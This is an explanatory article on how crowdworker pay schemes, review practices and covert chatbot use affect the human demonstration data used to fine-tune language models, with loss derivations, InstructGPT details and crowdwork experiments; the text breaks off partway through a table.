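# Crowdworker incentives and AI-written text in human demonstration data

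## How paid demonstrations become a model's behaviour

Human demonstration data is text that people write, usually for pay, to show a language model how it should answer. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer. AI companies train models to imitate these answers in a step called supervised fine-tuning, which is a large part of what turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Writers respond to what the job pays for, how fast they have to work, and which answers pass review. Since chatbots became widely available, some writers have also submitted chatbot output as their own. The model learns to imitate whatever submissions reviewers accept, including any chatbot output.

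### From instructions to a trained model

The pipeline begins with pre-training, in which a developer trains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A model at this stage has no particular tendency to follow the instructions in a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-3 received a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and produced three more writing assignments instead of a story.

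A requester (the laboratory or researcher who commissions and pays for the data) writes instructions describing a good answer. The requester often hires a vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workers. A worker reads a prompt, writes an answer and submits it. A reviewer then accepts or rejects it. If the job pays per accepted item, the worker earns nothing for a rejected answer. The accepted prompts and answers go back to the requester, who fine-tunes a pre-trained model on them.

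Reinforcement learning usually follows fine-tuning. The model generates its own answers, a grader (such as an automatic test or a second model trained on human ratings) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is the first stage with an explicit signal about how good an answer is. In fine-tuning, the reviewer's judgment of quality only determines which pairs are in the training data.

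### What the objective rewards

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ the accepted answer to it, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ the probability that the model gives to exactly that answer. Language models write one token at a time, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the answer's tokens. Prompt tokens supply context and add nothing to the loss. The formula is still current: the developers of A.X K1, a model trained on Korean and English, minimised the standard version of it in both of their fine-tuning stages, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

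Robotics researchers used the same method decades earlier and called it behaviour cloning. The system learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did, with no signal about whether the action was good. *Imitation Learning* (2021), a survey of that field, gives the same objective with "state" in place of "prompt" and "action" in place of "answer". The older research is useful here because it shows what the objective converges to.

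Take a kind of prompt that workers often can't answer, and suppose the dataset holds 100 accepted answers to it. Seventy admit ignorance and 30 bluff, meaning that they present a guess as fact. Let $b$ be the probability that the model bluffs on such a prompt. The part of the average loss that depends on $b$ is

$$-0.3\log b - 0.7\log(1-b)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.3/b = 0.7/(1-b)$, so $b = 0.3$, and the ideal imitator bluffs 30% of the time. Bluffing less than this increases the loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.61 at $b = 0.3$, 0.76 at $b = 0.1$ and 1.39 at $b = 0.01$, and it goes to infinity as $b$ goes to zero.

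Nothing about bluffing is special. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, gives the general identity. Write $q$ for the distribution of answers in the data and $p$ for the model's. Then

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, which training can't touch. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when $p = q$. So minimising the loss means copying the distribution, faults included. The imitation-learning literature has the same result for the simplest case, a model that can store a separate entry for every situation: *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives the optimum as the observed frequencies wherever there are data, and as uniform guessing everywhere else. (The second half doesn't carry over to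 language models, which fall back on similar prompts and on pre-training.)

It also doesn't matter to the objective who wrote what. When the data come from several demonstrators and carry no label for which one, the clone averages over them:

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\,p_j(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_j$ is the behaviour of demonstrator $j$, and the weight $w_j(x)$ is that demonstrator's share of the data for prompts of kind $x$. *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020) gives the same average for states and actions. Thirty bluffs from one prolific worker who always bluffs have the same effect as thirty scattered across the team. Because the weights depend on the kind of prompt, a worker who writes most of the legal answers largely sets the model's habits on legal questions. Some researchers have tried to undo the averaging. *REALM* (2026) replaces the ordinary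 loss with one that models each contributor's expertise, but the method requires a record of who produced each item. A requester who wants that option has to ask the vendor for worker identifiers, which can be pseudonyms.

How the loss is averaged can change the mixture. Some descriptions of the loss, including the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), divide each answer's loss by the answer's length. Taken literally, and averaged over answers, this gives each short answer more weight. If the 30 bluffs were half as long as the 70 honest answers, the optimal share of bluffs would rise from 30% to about 46% ($30/(30+35)$). Averaging over all the tokens in the dataset avoids this, so it is worth checking which average the training code uses.

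These results describe an ideal imitator, so the 30% figure is more a reference point than a forecast. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that the imitator converges to the demonstrator's distribution as data increases, if the model class contains the demonstrator's behaviour. In practice, fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model with its own tendencies, the data rarely include a hundred answers to one prompt, and the developer chooses when to stop training. Sampling settings then change the rate again. Still, none of these factors reliably moves the model towards what the requester wanted.

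That is because the requester's intent appears nowhere in the formula. It acts only through which answers workers write and which ones reviewers accept. If workers bluff in a share $q$ of their submissions, and reviewers accept a fraction $a_b$ of the bluffs and $a_h$ of the honest answers, then the share of bluffs in the training data is

$$\frac{q\,a_b}{q\,a_b + (1-q)\,a_h}$$

Suppose workers submit 125 answers, of which 40 bluff, and reviewers reject 10 of the bluffs and 15 of the honest answers. That leaves the 30-in-100 dataset above. If reviewers had caught 30 of the bluffs and still rejected 15 honest answers, the share of bluffs would have fallen to 12.5%. Reviewers who like confident prose and reject hedged answers would push the share above the 32% that workers submitted. The written instructions could be the same in every case.

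### InstructGPT

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, is still the best public account of the whole process. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor. They screened candidates on four things: how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive, how closely their rankings of model answers matched the researchers' rankings, how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts (which the researchers scored from 1 to 7), and which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were soft, at 75% agreement on the first two and 6 out of 7 on the third. The screening therefore tested writing, but only on a small set of sensitive prompts, and it gave considerable weight to agreement with the researchers.

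The demonstration set had 12,725 training prompts. Workers wrote 11,295 of them, OpenAI's customers supplied the other 1,430, and workers wrote the answers to both. The set contained fewer than 12,725 independent pieces of writing, because the researchers built several training items out of one instruction by varying the examples that went with it. The answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the workers' own prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. If the 40 workers had split the writing evenly, each person's habits would have shaped 2.5% of the answers.

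The instructions changed over the project. Workers were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This matters for the bluffing example, because the training instructions gave workers at least some reason to write a useful-sounding guess rather than admit ignorance. The researchers acknowledged this kind of dependence, describing their models as aligned to the preferences of a particular set of workers. They said those preferences were influenced by, among other things, the instructions, the people who gave them, and the fact that this was "a paid job".

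Training ran for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The fit to held-out demonstrations was already getting worse after the first pass, but further training raised both human ratings and the score from a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which answers workers prefer. The final version was chosen by that score. So even in this standard example, the released fine-tuned model was not the one that best matched the distribution of demonstrations, because human judgement also influenced the choice through the reward model.

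Workers then ranked between four and nine model answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained the reward model on these rankings and used reinforcement learning to optimise the fine-tuned model against it. Workers preferred the result to the model trained on demonstrations alone, and preferred that model to GPT-3. The demonstrations still had some influence on the final model because the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted from its fine-tuned starting point. To change a habit learned in fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had to raise the reward by more than the penalty.

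Less has been published about the workforce since InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, summarises InstructGPT's hiring and screening but reports no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

### Who writes the demonstrations now

In 2022 people had to write the answers, because no model wrote well enough. That changed with GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Lambert judges that synthetic data (text that a model generates) "has largely won" for supervised fine-tuning, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. He thinks stronger models now give better answers than most human writers can provide at scale. Scale is a large part of synthetic data's advantage. The mean lengths in the InstructGPT paper imply about 6.5 million tokens for its entire demonstration set, including prompts. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert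 puts OpenThoughts 3, a public set of reasoning examples from 2025, at about 10 billion tokens.

Technical reports from 2026 fit his account. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on the open models of that name, describes using two other developers' models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both to invent tasks and to carry them out. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a Turkish reasoning model and the 15,991 examples assembled for it, of which a DeepSeek model wrote the mathematics portion. *Motif 3* (2026) drew mainly on selected datasets from Nvidia's Nemotron family, at least one of which consists of synthetic dialogues.

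Models have taken over part of the reviewing as well. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting more than ten million Chinese and English pairs to fewer than 100,000, partly by reward-model score. The K2-Horizon team, by contrast, left verification out of many of its pipelines. Either way, a model trained on a teacher model's answers converges towards the teacher's mixture of answers, as filtered by whatever process is used to accept them.

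People still have a role in these pipelines. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes automated systems that generate tasks with reference solutions, but DeepSeek builds many of the tasks from working sessions that employees and outside partners contributed. The Index developers constructed and annotated extra data for the kinds of instruction their model handled badly. People supply raw material and help correct weaknesses, and little of their work resembles answering thousands of ordinary prompts.

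Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue by contrast that post-training (everything after pre-training) relies heavily on human annotation, often by experts. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI took in about $870 million in one year and expected $2 billion in 2025. This is compatible with Lambert's view, since he is discussing who writes most of the answers and they are discussing where the money goes. A vendor's revenue covers ratings, test questions and checkable solutions as well as demonstrations. Lambert also notes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data, meaning judgements about which of two answers is better, as a competitive advantage.

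Whether it is worth paying people for data depends on the budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, spent equal sums on human and synthetic preference data and trained models on each. Synthetic data did well for as little as $200 to $400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and never caught up on summarisation. One widely used human source also did much worse than another, and cleaning did not close the gap. The study tested preference data, not demonstrations, so the figures don't transfer directly, but the gap between the human sources is a reason not to assume that data is good because people produced it.

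Hand-written demonstrations are probably a small and shrinking share of the items used to train large general-purpose models. Requesters increasingly buy them for the areas where models are weak, which are expert problems, unusual formats and languages with little good text. Any percentage for the whole industry would be guesswork, because phrases like "primarily from selected datasets" can't be converted into one.

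 The A.X K1 developers, for instance, took most of their English data from open repositories but had to build the Korean part entirely in-house.

Covert chatbot use does the most damage in those places, because the requester is paying for something the chatbot can't yet supply. The datasets there also tend to be small, so each example has more influence on the model. Requesters have good reason to commission small sets, since researchers have found that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. If ten people write a thousand demonstrations between them, each person supplies, on average, a tenth of what the model learns to imitate.

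## Working out what the worker is rewarded for

Reviewers decide which answers enter the training data, so a worker's reward for a good answer depends on what reviewers can see and on the consequences of their verdict. Before buying anything, a requester can diagram which features of an answer can affect the worker's payoff, then calculate how likely detection must be to make covert chatbot use unprofitable.

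### The job as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are decisions, payoffs and other relevant facts, joined by arrows that never form a loop (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing, and any other arrow shows that one thing causally affects another. *Agent Incentives* uses these diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will try to influence, but influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions, and the method works just as well for a person doing a job.

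Take a worker on a piece rate, which is a fixed sum per accepted item. The decision is how to produce the text: write it, copy it from a website, paraphrase an existing answer, or have a chatbot write it. The worker sees the prompt, the instructions, the pay and the deadline beforehand, so arrows run from these into the decision. Four main routes lead out of it:

- method → text → reviewer's verdict → payment for the item
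- method → text → reviewer's verdict → future work
- method → minutes spent → earnings from other items
- method → text → real helpfulness → what the trained model learns

Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a graph with one decision, the decision-maker can have an incentive to influence something as a means to a payoff only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that thing to the payoff. They define such an incentive by asking whether the payoff would change if the decision could alter that one thing and leave everything else alone.

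The worker has an incentive to influence the verdict on their answer, because payment and future work both depend on it. They have no such incentive to influence what the model learns, since they have usually been paid long before anyone trains on the answer. Their choice may still affect the model a great deal, but only as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as an incentive, even when every optimal choice pushes the side effect in the same direction.

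Helpfulness affects a worker's pay only as far as reviewers can detect it. When a worker could either bluff or look up the answer, a reviewer who checks the claim makes the verdict depend on accuracy. If the reviewer only reads for tone and length, both answers earn the same money, and the researched one takes longer.

Before buying data, a requester can list the qualities the answers should have and, for each one, write down who would notice if it were missing and what the worker would then lose. If either entry is blank, the requester is relying on the worker's goodwill for that quality.

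In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. The instructions asked for the most important information in at least 100 words and warned that the researchers would inspect some summaries by hand. Software can count words, so length could affect whether each summary was accepted. Coverage of the important points mattered only when someone compared the summary with the abstract. The instructions had no rule about chatbots, and whether a person wrote the summary could affect pay only if an inspector recognised chatbot text and rejected it.

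The same diagram shows what information would benefit the worker. Everitt and colleagues count a piece of information as valuable if adding an arrow from it to the decision can raise the best attainable payoff. Knowing which items reviewers will inspect is valuable in this sense, because the worker can write those by hand and use a chatbot for the others. Planted test items therefore protect a dataset only if workers can't tell them from ordinary ones.

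If the graph has no path, the incentive is ruled out, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible for some payoffs and probabilities. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph also can't rank incentives by strength. The theorem covers a single decision, so reviewers need their own diagram. A reviewer paid a fixed fee per verdict gains by reading faster unless someone checks the verdicts.

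### The break-even chance of detection

We can compare the incentives to answer honestly and to use a chatbot by how each affects the worker's earnings. Let $w$ be the pay per item, $t_h$ the time an honest answer takes, and $t_c$ the time it takes with a chatbot. Let $d$ be the chance that a reviewer catches the chatbot use, and $L$ the future earnings the worker loses if caught. We assume for now that reviewers accept all honest work and that the worker can fill any saved time with similar items.

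Honest work earns $w/t_h$ per minute. With a chatbot, the worker receives $w$ with probability $1-d$ and loses $L$ with probability $d$, so the expected gain per item is $(1-d)w - dL$, or $w - d(w+L)$. The two methods pay equally per minute when

$$\frac{w - d(w+L)}{t_c} = \frac{w}{t_h}$$

Solving for $d$ gives the break-even chance of detection:

$$d^{*} = \frac{w\,(1 - t_c/t_h)}{w + L}$$

The threshold $d^{*}$ is the value of the time saved by using a chatbot divided by what the worker loses if caught. If the real chance of detection is below $d^{*}$, the worker is better off using the chatbot.

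Veselovsky and colleagues paid $1 per summary and conservatively estimated that each would take about four minutes, which comes to $15 an hour. If we assume that a chatbot cuts this to one minute, the three minutes saved are worth 75 cents. If detection costs the worker only the item's pay, $L = 0$ and $d^{*}$ is 75%. If it also costs $50 of future earnings, $d^{*}$ falls to $0.75/51$, or about 1.5%.

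| Chatbot time per item | No future loss | $5 future loss | $50 future loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 75% | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 minutes | 25% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

When the only penalty is non-payment, occasional inspection can't make honest work the better-paid choice on this task, because even an infallible reviewer would have to check three items in four. Occasional inspection can be enough if workers also face a modest future loss, $L$. If reviewers check one item in five and recognise half of the chatbot text they see, the chance of detection, $d$, is 10%, and using the chatbot pays less than honest work once $L$ exceeds $6.50.

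$L$ is what the worker would have earned from the rest of the project minus what they could earn elsewhere in the same time, since a worker who loses one job can usually find another. For someone with 40 hours left at $15 who could earn $12 elsewhere, $L$ is $120. On an open platform the loss can be much smaller. Requesters often admit only workers whose past approval rate is above some cutoff, such as 98%. A worker with 100 approved items and no rejections falls below that cutoff after three rejections, while one with 5,000 approved items falls below it after 103. If only the approval rate is at stake, experienced workers can therefore have many items rejected before they lose access to these tasks.

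It might seem that the answer is to make $L$ as large as possible, but large penalties have two costs. One falls on honest workers whom reviewers wrongly accuse. If this happens to a share $r$ of honest items, with the same loss $L$, an honest item earns $w - r(w+L)$ on average. In the example with $L = \$50$, a 1% rate of false accusation cuts the average from $1 to 49 cents, and a 2% rate makes it slightly negative. The break-even chance also rises, to

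$$d^{*} = \frac{w\,(1 - t_c/t_h)}{w + L} + r\,\frac{t_c}{t_h}$$

The increase is small, so the main effect is that careful workers are better off leaving. They already face some risk of this kind, because MTurk employers may decline to pay for work and still keep it (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018, *Can reputation discipline the gig economy?*).

A heavy penalty combined with weak detection also gives workers who would use a chatbot anyway a good reason to hide it better. Suppose a worker can spend two extra minutes rewording the chatbot's answer, at a cost of 50 cents in lost time. When $L = 0$, the rewording is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of detection by 50 percentage points. When $L = \$50$, a reduction of one point is enough.

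### Money alone predicts too much cheating

On Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies, the monetary case for chatbot use looks strong. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched workers' ChatGPT histories to their submission records and found that researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, almost exactly the same rate as unassisted ones. Even if every rejection of an assisted submission was for chatbot use, $d$ was 0.4%. For the $1 summary, a chance that low would deter a worker who cared only about money only if $L$ were above about $185. Yet assistance appeared in only about 1% of submissions.

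Some of the gap has ordinary explanations. Many research tasks are questionnaires on which a chatbot saves little or no time, so $t_c$ is close to $t_h$. Workers also can't see the approval statistics, so they act on their own estimate of the chance of detection. A long-standing account may be worth more than $185. Still, many such explanations would have to combine to produce a figure of 1%, and there is independent evidence that many people turn down money they could get by cheating.

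The formula has room for such motives. Let $e$ be the value to the worker of the effort that a chatbot saves, beyond the time, and $m$ the amount the worker would give up to avoid cheating on one item. Then

$$d^{*} = \frac{w\,(1 - t_c/t_h) + e - m}{w + L}$$

Ignoring effort, anyone with an $m$ above 75 cents will write the $1 summary honestly even if detection is impossible.

Economists measure reluctance to lie by asking people to roll a die or flip a coin in private and paying them according to what they report. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, combines data from 90 papers that used such tasks, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the experiments that repeated the task, fewer than 1 in 20 participants always reported the winning side of the coin.

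The stakes in these experiments ranged from a few cents to $50, and the amount of lying stayed about the same throughout. A fixed $m$ doesn't fit this result, because someone whose reluctance to lie is worth 75 cents should lie when offered $50. It makes more sense to think of a workforce as a mixture of people who won't cheat for any sum a task is likely to offer and people who need little encouragement. The break-even formula describes the second group but doesn't show how large it is.

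The size of the group seems to differ a lot between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, with the same pay and approval-rate cutoff. Their checks, based mainly on copying and pasting, flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together. *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (2021) had also reported considerable differences between sites in a comparison that covered honesty, attention and comprehension. In *Erratum to Peer et al. (2021) Data quality of platforms and panels*, Peer, Rothschild and colleagues later corrected some of the honesty figures but kept the conclusions. So the choice of platform may matter more than any realistic change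 in $w$.

Honesty also gives less protection against laziness than against lying. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, asked MTurk workers to flip a coin ten times and paid a bonus of 10 cents for each head they reported. Workers reported 6.33 heads on average, where honest reporting would give 5. They took about 27% of the available gain, close to the figure in the combined studies, and 17.8% claimed all ten heads. But 42.6% answered in under 30 seconds, too quickly to have flipped a coin ten times. Skipping the flips saved time and effort but brought no extra bonus, since nobody could check the number either way. When the researchers asked workers beforehand to swear to answer truthfully, the share claiming ten heads fell to 12.9%, but the share answering too quickly barely changed.

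Covert chatbot use often looks more like skipping the flips than like claiming ten heads, especially when the instructions don't cover chatbots. A worker may feel no need to lie. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which roughly two-thirds said they had never used a language model on open-ended questions. Those who abstained tended to cite authenticity and validity, and one of the researchers summed up their view as "it would be cheating". Those who had used one most often said they needed help expressing their thoughts, and many used it when the instructions were unclear. For them the chatbot was a writing aid, so a small $m$ may reflect a different idea of what the job allows.

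People also care about being seen as honest. *Preferences for Truth-telling* used new experiments to test rival explanations for why people tell the truth, and concluded that they mainly want to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive depends on an audience, which fits an experiment in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) where participants used ChatGPT less when humans assessed their work. A human reader can therefore have some effect even when they are poor at spotting chatbot text.

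Workers may use chatbots more to save effort than to save time. Xu and Malkin expected the people they flagged to finish faster, but their median time was 606.5 seconds, against 372 seconds for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison is confounded by platform, since 41 of the 46 flagged people were on MTurk and nearly all the others were on Prolific. Time on the page also includes time spent on other things in other tabs. If chatbot users do save no time, the first term of the numerator is zero or negative and only $e$ is left to explain their choice. Paying more per item would then do little to change that choice, because workers would still find composing an answer more tiring than pasting one.

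There is also some evidence that habit matters. In the Prolific records, each standard-deviation increase in a person's daily ChatGPT use was associated with roughly double the odds of assistance on a given submission. Higher rewards and longer tasks were also associated with more assistance, as the formula predicts, although better-paid tasks differ from others in many ways. The evidence that interest in the task matters is weaker. Zulkey's article suggests that boredom or burnout might tempt people to use a chatbot, but when Xu and Malkin doubled the length and pay of their survey, they flagged 1 of 50 people instead of 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

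### The same job at an hourly rate

According to *wages of paycuts*, a paper on online labour markets, marketplaces such as Upwork often pay by the hour and the hiring firm monitors the work closely, while MTurk pays by the task. Under hourly pay, a worker usually loses no pay directly when an item is rejected, so the diagram no longer has an arrow from the verdict to payment. The verdict matters only through its effect on future work. The diagram also gains a path from the decision to payment, through the hours the worker reports.

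People can be more candid when their pay doesn't depend on how their answers are judged. *Chatbots in Disguise* (Singh, Garofalo and colleagues, 2025) describes an interview study on mental-health chatbots at the research institute Data & Society. One participant had given vague, rehearsed answers for nearly 25 minutes when the researchers told him that he would be paid either way. He then admitted that he rarely used such tools for mental health, and explained how people use ChatGPT to prepare for paid interviews. This is a single case, and the reassurance also removed his reason to try hard to be useful. Hourly pay likewise makes workers who write demonstrations more candid but removes their reason to try hard.

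To redo the calculation, let $u$ be the value to the worker of a minute that a chatbot frees up. The worker now loses only $L$ on detection, because the hours are already paid, so the chatbot is worth using whenever $d$ is below

$$d^{*} = \frac{u\,(t_h - t_c) + e - m}{L}$$

The value of $u$ depends on how well the vendor can measure time. If monitoring software keeps the worker at the desk, a freed minute is only a minute of rest. At 5 cents a minute, leaving out $e$ and $m$, the three minutes saved are worth 15 cents, and with $L = \$50$ the break-even chance of detection is 0.3%, compared with 1.5% under the piece rate. If nobody checks the timesheet, the worker can finish in one minute, bill for four and spend the other three on paid work elsewhere. Each freed minute is then worth 25 cents, and the break-even chance returns to 1.5%. If $L$ is zero, the chatbot is never a bad choice financially,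 however likely detection is, and only $m$ discourages its use.

Quotas can completely undo the advantage of hourly pay. Suppose a vendor pays $15 an hour but drops anyone who delivers fewer than 15 answers an hour, which allows four minutes per answer. A careful worker who needs five minutes will lose the job by working honestly, but will lose it for using a chatbot only if a reviewer notices. That worker has a financial incentive to use a chatbot unless detection is certain. A requester who agrees an hourly rate with a vendor should also ask how many answers the vendor expects per hour and what happens to workers who fall short.

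## Choosing pay, deadlines and review rules

Workers can also save effort without using a chatbot. They can skip looking up a fact, skip rereading a draft or stop at the first acceptable version, and the terms of the job affect these choices too. Most experiments on these effects used short tasks on Mechanical Turk with known right answers, such as finding spelling mistakes. They give better evidence of the direction of a payment scheme's effect than of its size for people writing demonstrations.

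### Paying more

In experiments on MTurk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that workers completed more tasks when each task paid more, but did not do them any better. Higher-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so they may have felt no better paid than anyone else. Other teams have seen the same pattern, and a requester could reasonably conclude that higher pay increases the amount of work done but not its quality.

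Extra pay sometimes improves quality as well. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) had 1,000 MTurk workers proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. The base pay was 50 cents. After accepting the job, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar regardless of their work, and others that they would get it if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. A control group heard nothing about a bonus. Half the workers in each group also read that finding a single mistake would guarantee the 50 cents, and every article had one in its opening lines.

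Without the guarantee, workers who could earn the quality bonus and workers who got the extra dollar regardless of quality both found 1.3 more mistakes on average than the control group. The quality bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging 97 cents per worker against $1.50. The extra pay came to about 36 cents for each additional mistake found, against 77 cents when everyone got the dollar. Reading the guarantee lowered the number of mistakes workers found by 1.5 when there was no bonus and by 1.3 when everyone got the dollar.

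Ho and colleagues think that workers on MTurk treat ordinary pay as conditional, because a requester might reject poor work and nobody knows how poor is too poor. In their model, a worker who produces work of quality $q$ expects to gain

$$U(q) = p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q) - c(q)$$

where $p$ is the base pay, $b$ the bonus, $c(q)$ the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are the worker's own guesses. At the best $q$, the derivative is zero:

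$$p\,\frac{d\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)}{dq} + b\,\frac{d\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)}{dq} = c'(q)$$

A higher base rate improves the work only if workers believe that better work is more likely to pass review. Guaranteed payment removes that incentive. The same condition would explain why earlier experiments found no effect, if their tasks were easy or their instructions made the standard clear. On a platform like Prolific, where researchers approve nearly everything, experienced workers have little reason to connect quality with payment, so a higher rate may do more to attract people than to improve their answers.

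The size of a bonus and the target for earning it matter too. In further proofreading experiments, a five-cent bonus on top of 50 cents made little difference, and each extra dollar of bonus went with about 1.4 more mistakes found, with diminishing returns. Bonuses for finding 75% of the mistakes that others had found were effective, and bonuses for finding 25% probably were. Requiring all of them brought no significant improvement, perhaps because some people gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25%, possibly because the percentage sounded harder, though the two targets are almost the same with 20 planted mistakes.

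Ho and colleagues then tried the idea on other tasks. A quality bonus helped people spot differences between pictures, but did very little for reading handwriting, where the control group was already 95% accurate. It also failed to improve transcription of short clips of heavily accented speech, even though accuracy was only 75%. Workers who spent longer did better on the proofreading and picture tasks, and each extra minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found. Time and quality were not significantly related for handwriting or speech. The researchers therefore suggest running a small pilot at a fixed rate and plotting time against quality before offering a bonus.

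Plotting quality against time in a pilot works well for demonstrations, with two adjustments. The effect of extra time probably depends on the kind of prompt, so each kind should have its own plot. More time helps with a question that needs research but may do nothing for a request to rephrase a sentence. It is also safer to run the pilot with writers whom someone can watch at work. If a few people paste in fluent chatbot answers after one minute, the relationship between time and quality will look weaker than it is for people who write their own.

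### Paying by the item, the hour or the feature

The unit of payment can matter even when average earnings are about the same. In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues asked MTurk workers to mark the dips that a passing planet causes in a graph of a star's brightness. The researchers had added simulated dips to some graphs, so they knew the right answers. They paid some workers per graph, some per mark and some per minute, at rates chosen in a pilot to come out at roughly $5 an hour. Volunteers on a public astronomy project had already marked the same graphs.

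| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Marks that were correct | Dips found | Cost per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% | 3.3 cents |
| 1.97 cents per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% | 3.7 cents |
| 8 cents per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 4.6 cents |
| Volunteers | not comparable | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% | none |

Workers on hourly pay took about 60% longer over each graph than workers paid per graph, and were more accurate on both measures. Hourly pay also cost about 40% more per graph. Workers paid per mark made roughly 40% more marks than the others, and their marks were the least likely to be right. Mao and colleagues doubt that this was all dishonesty. Someone who earns two cents for each dip they mark may see a dip more often when the graph is ambiguous. For the same reason, a vendor that pays by the word, conversation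 turn or correction is likely to get more of whatever it pays for.

Pay in this experiment didn't depend on accuracy, and the researchers needed a different safeguard for each pay scheme. They made everyone spend at least five seconds on a graph, allowed at most eight marks, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Even so, workers on hourly pay were inactive for 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the other groups.

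Vague standards can make people put more effort into each answer, but they can also drive careful workers away. In the exit survey, many workers said they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough, and some feared a rejection that would damage their approval rate. A requester who plans to keep the same writers for months should probably tell them clearly what passes.

When the Safelite Glass Corporation moved its windscreen fitters from hourly wages to piece rates, productivity rose by 44% and the fitters earned more. But Mao and colleagues point out that company policy discouraged shoddy fitting. Customers also tend to complain about a badly fitted windscreen, while crowdworkers almost never hear about a false sentence they wrote in a demonstration.

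Another option is to pay only for a completed batch. Mason and Watts compared this with an equivalent piece rate and got better work for less money. Someone who stops after writing eight answers out of ten loses the pay for all eight, so they have a reason to finish but no particular reason to take care over the last two. A reviewer who samples a batch should therefore include some answers from the end.

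### What reviewers can see

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out that when an employer can measure only some parts of a job, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest. If people will do a reasonable job without a bonus, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. Their examples included teachers whose pay depends on test scores. The argument also fits demonstrations well, because a reviewer can judge length and polish in seconds but may need ten minutes to check a fact.

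Suppose a worker earns $1 for a four-minute answer, and that 20% of answers contain a factual error unless the worker spends two extra minutes checking. At $15 an hour, those minutes cost the worker 50 cents. If reviewers notice one error in ten and reject the answer, checking raises the chance of payment by 2 percentage points, which is worth 2 cents. Checking would be worthwhile only if a rejection also cost the worker $24 in future earnings. If reviewers noticed every error, that amount would fall to $1.50.

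One in ten is a plausible figure. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how tone affects the errors people notice. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers on Prolific, all native English speakers with perfect approval records, marked which kinds of error each answer contained. The researchers then checked a subset more carefully themselves.

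| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
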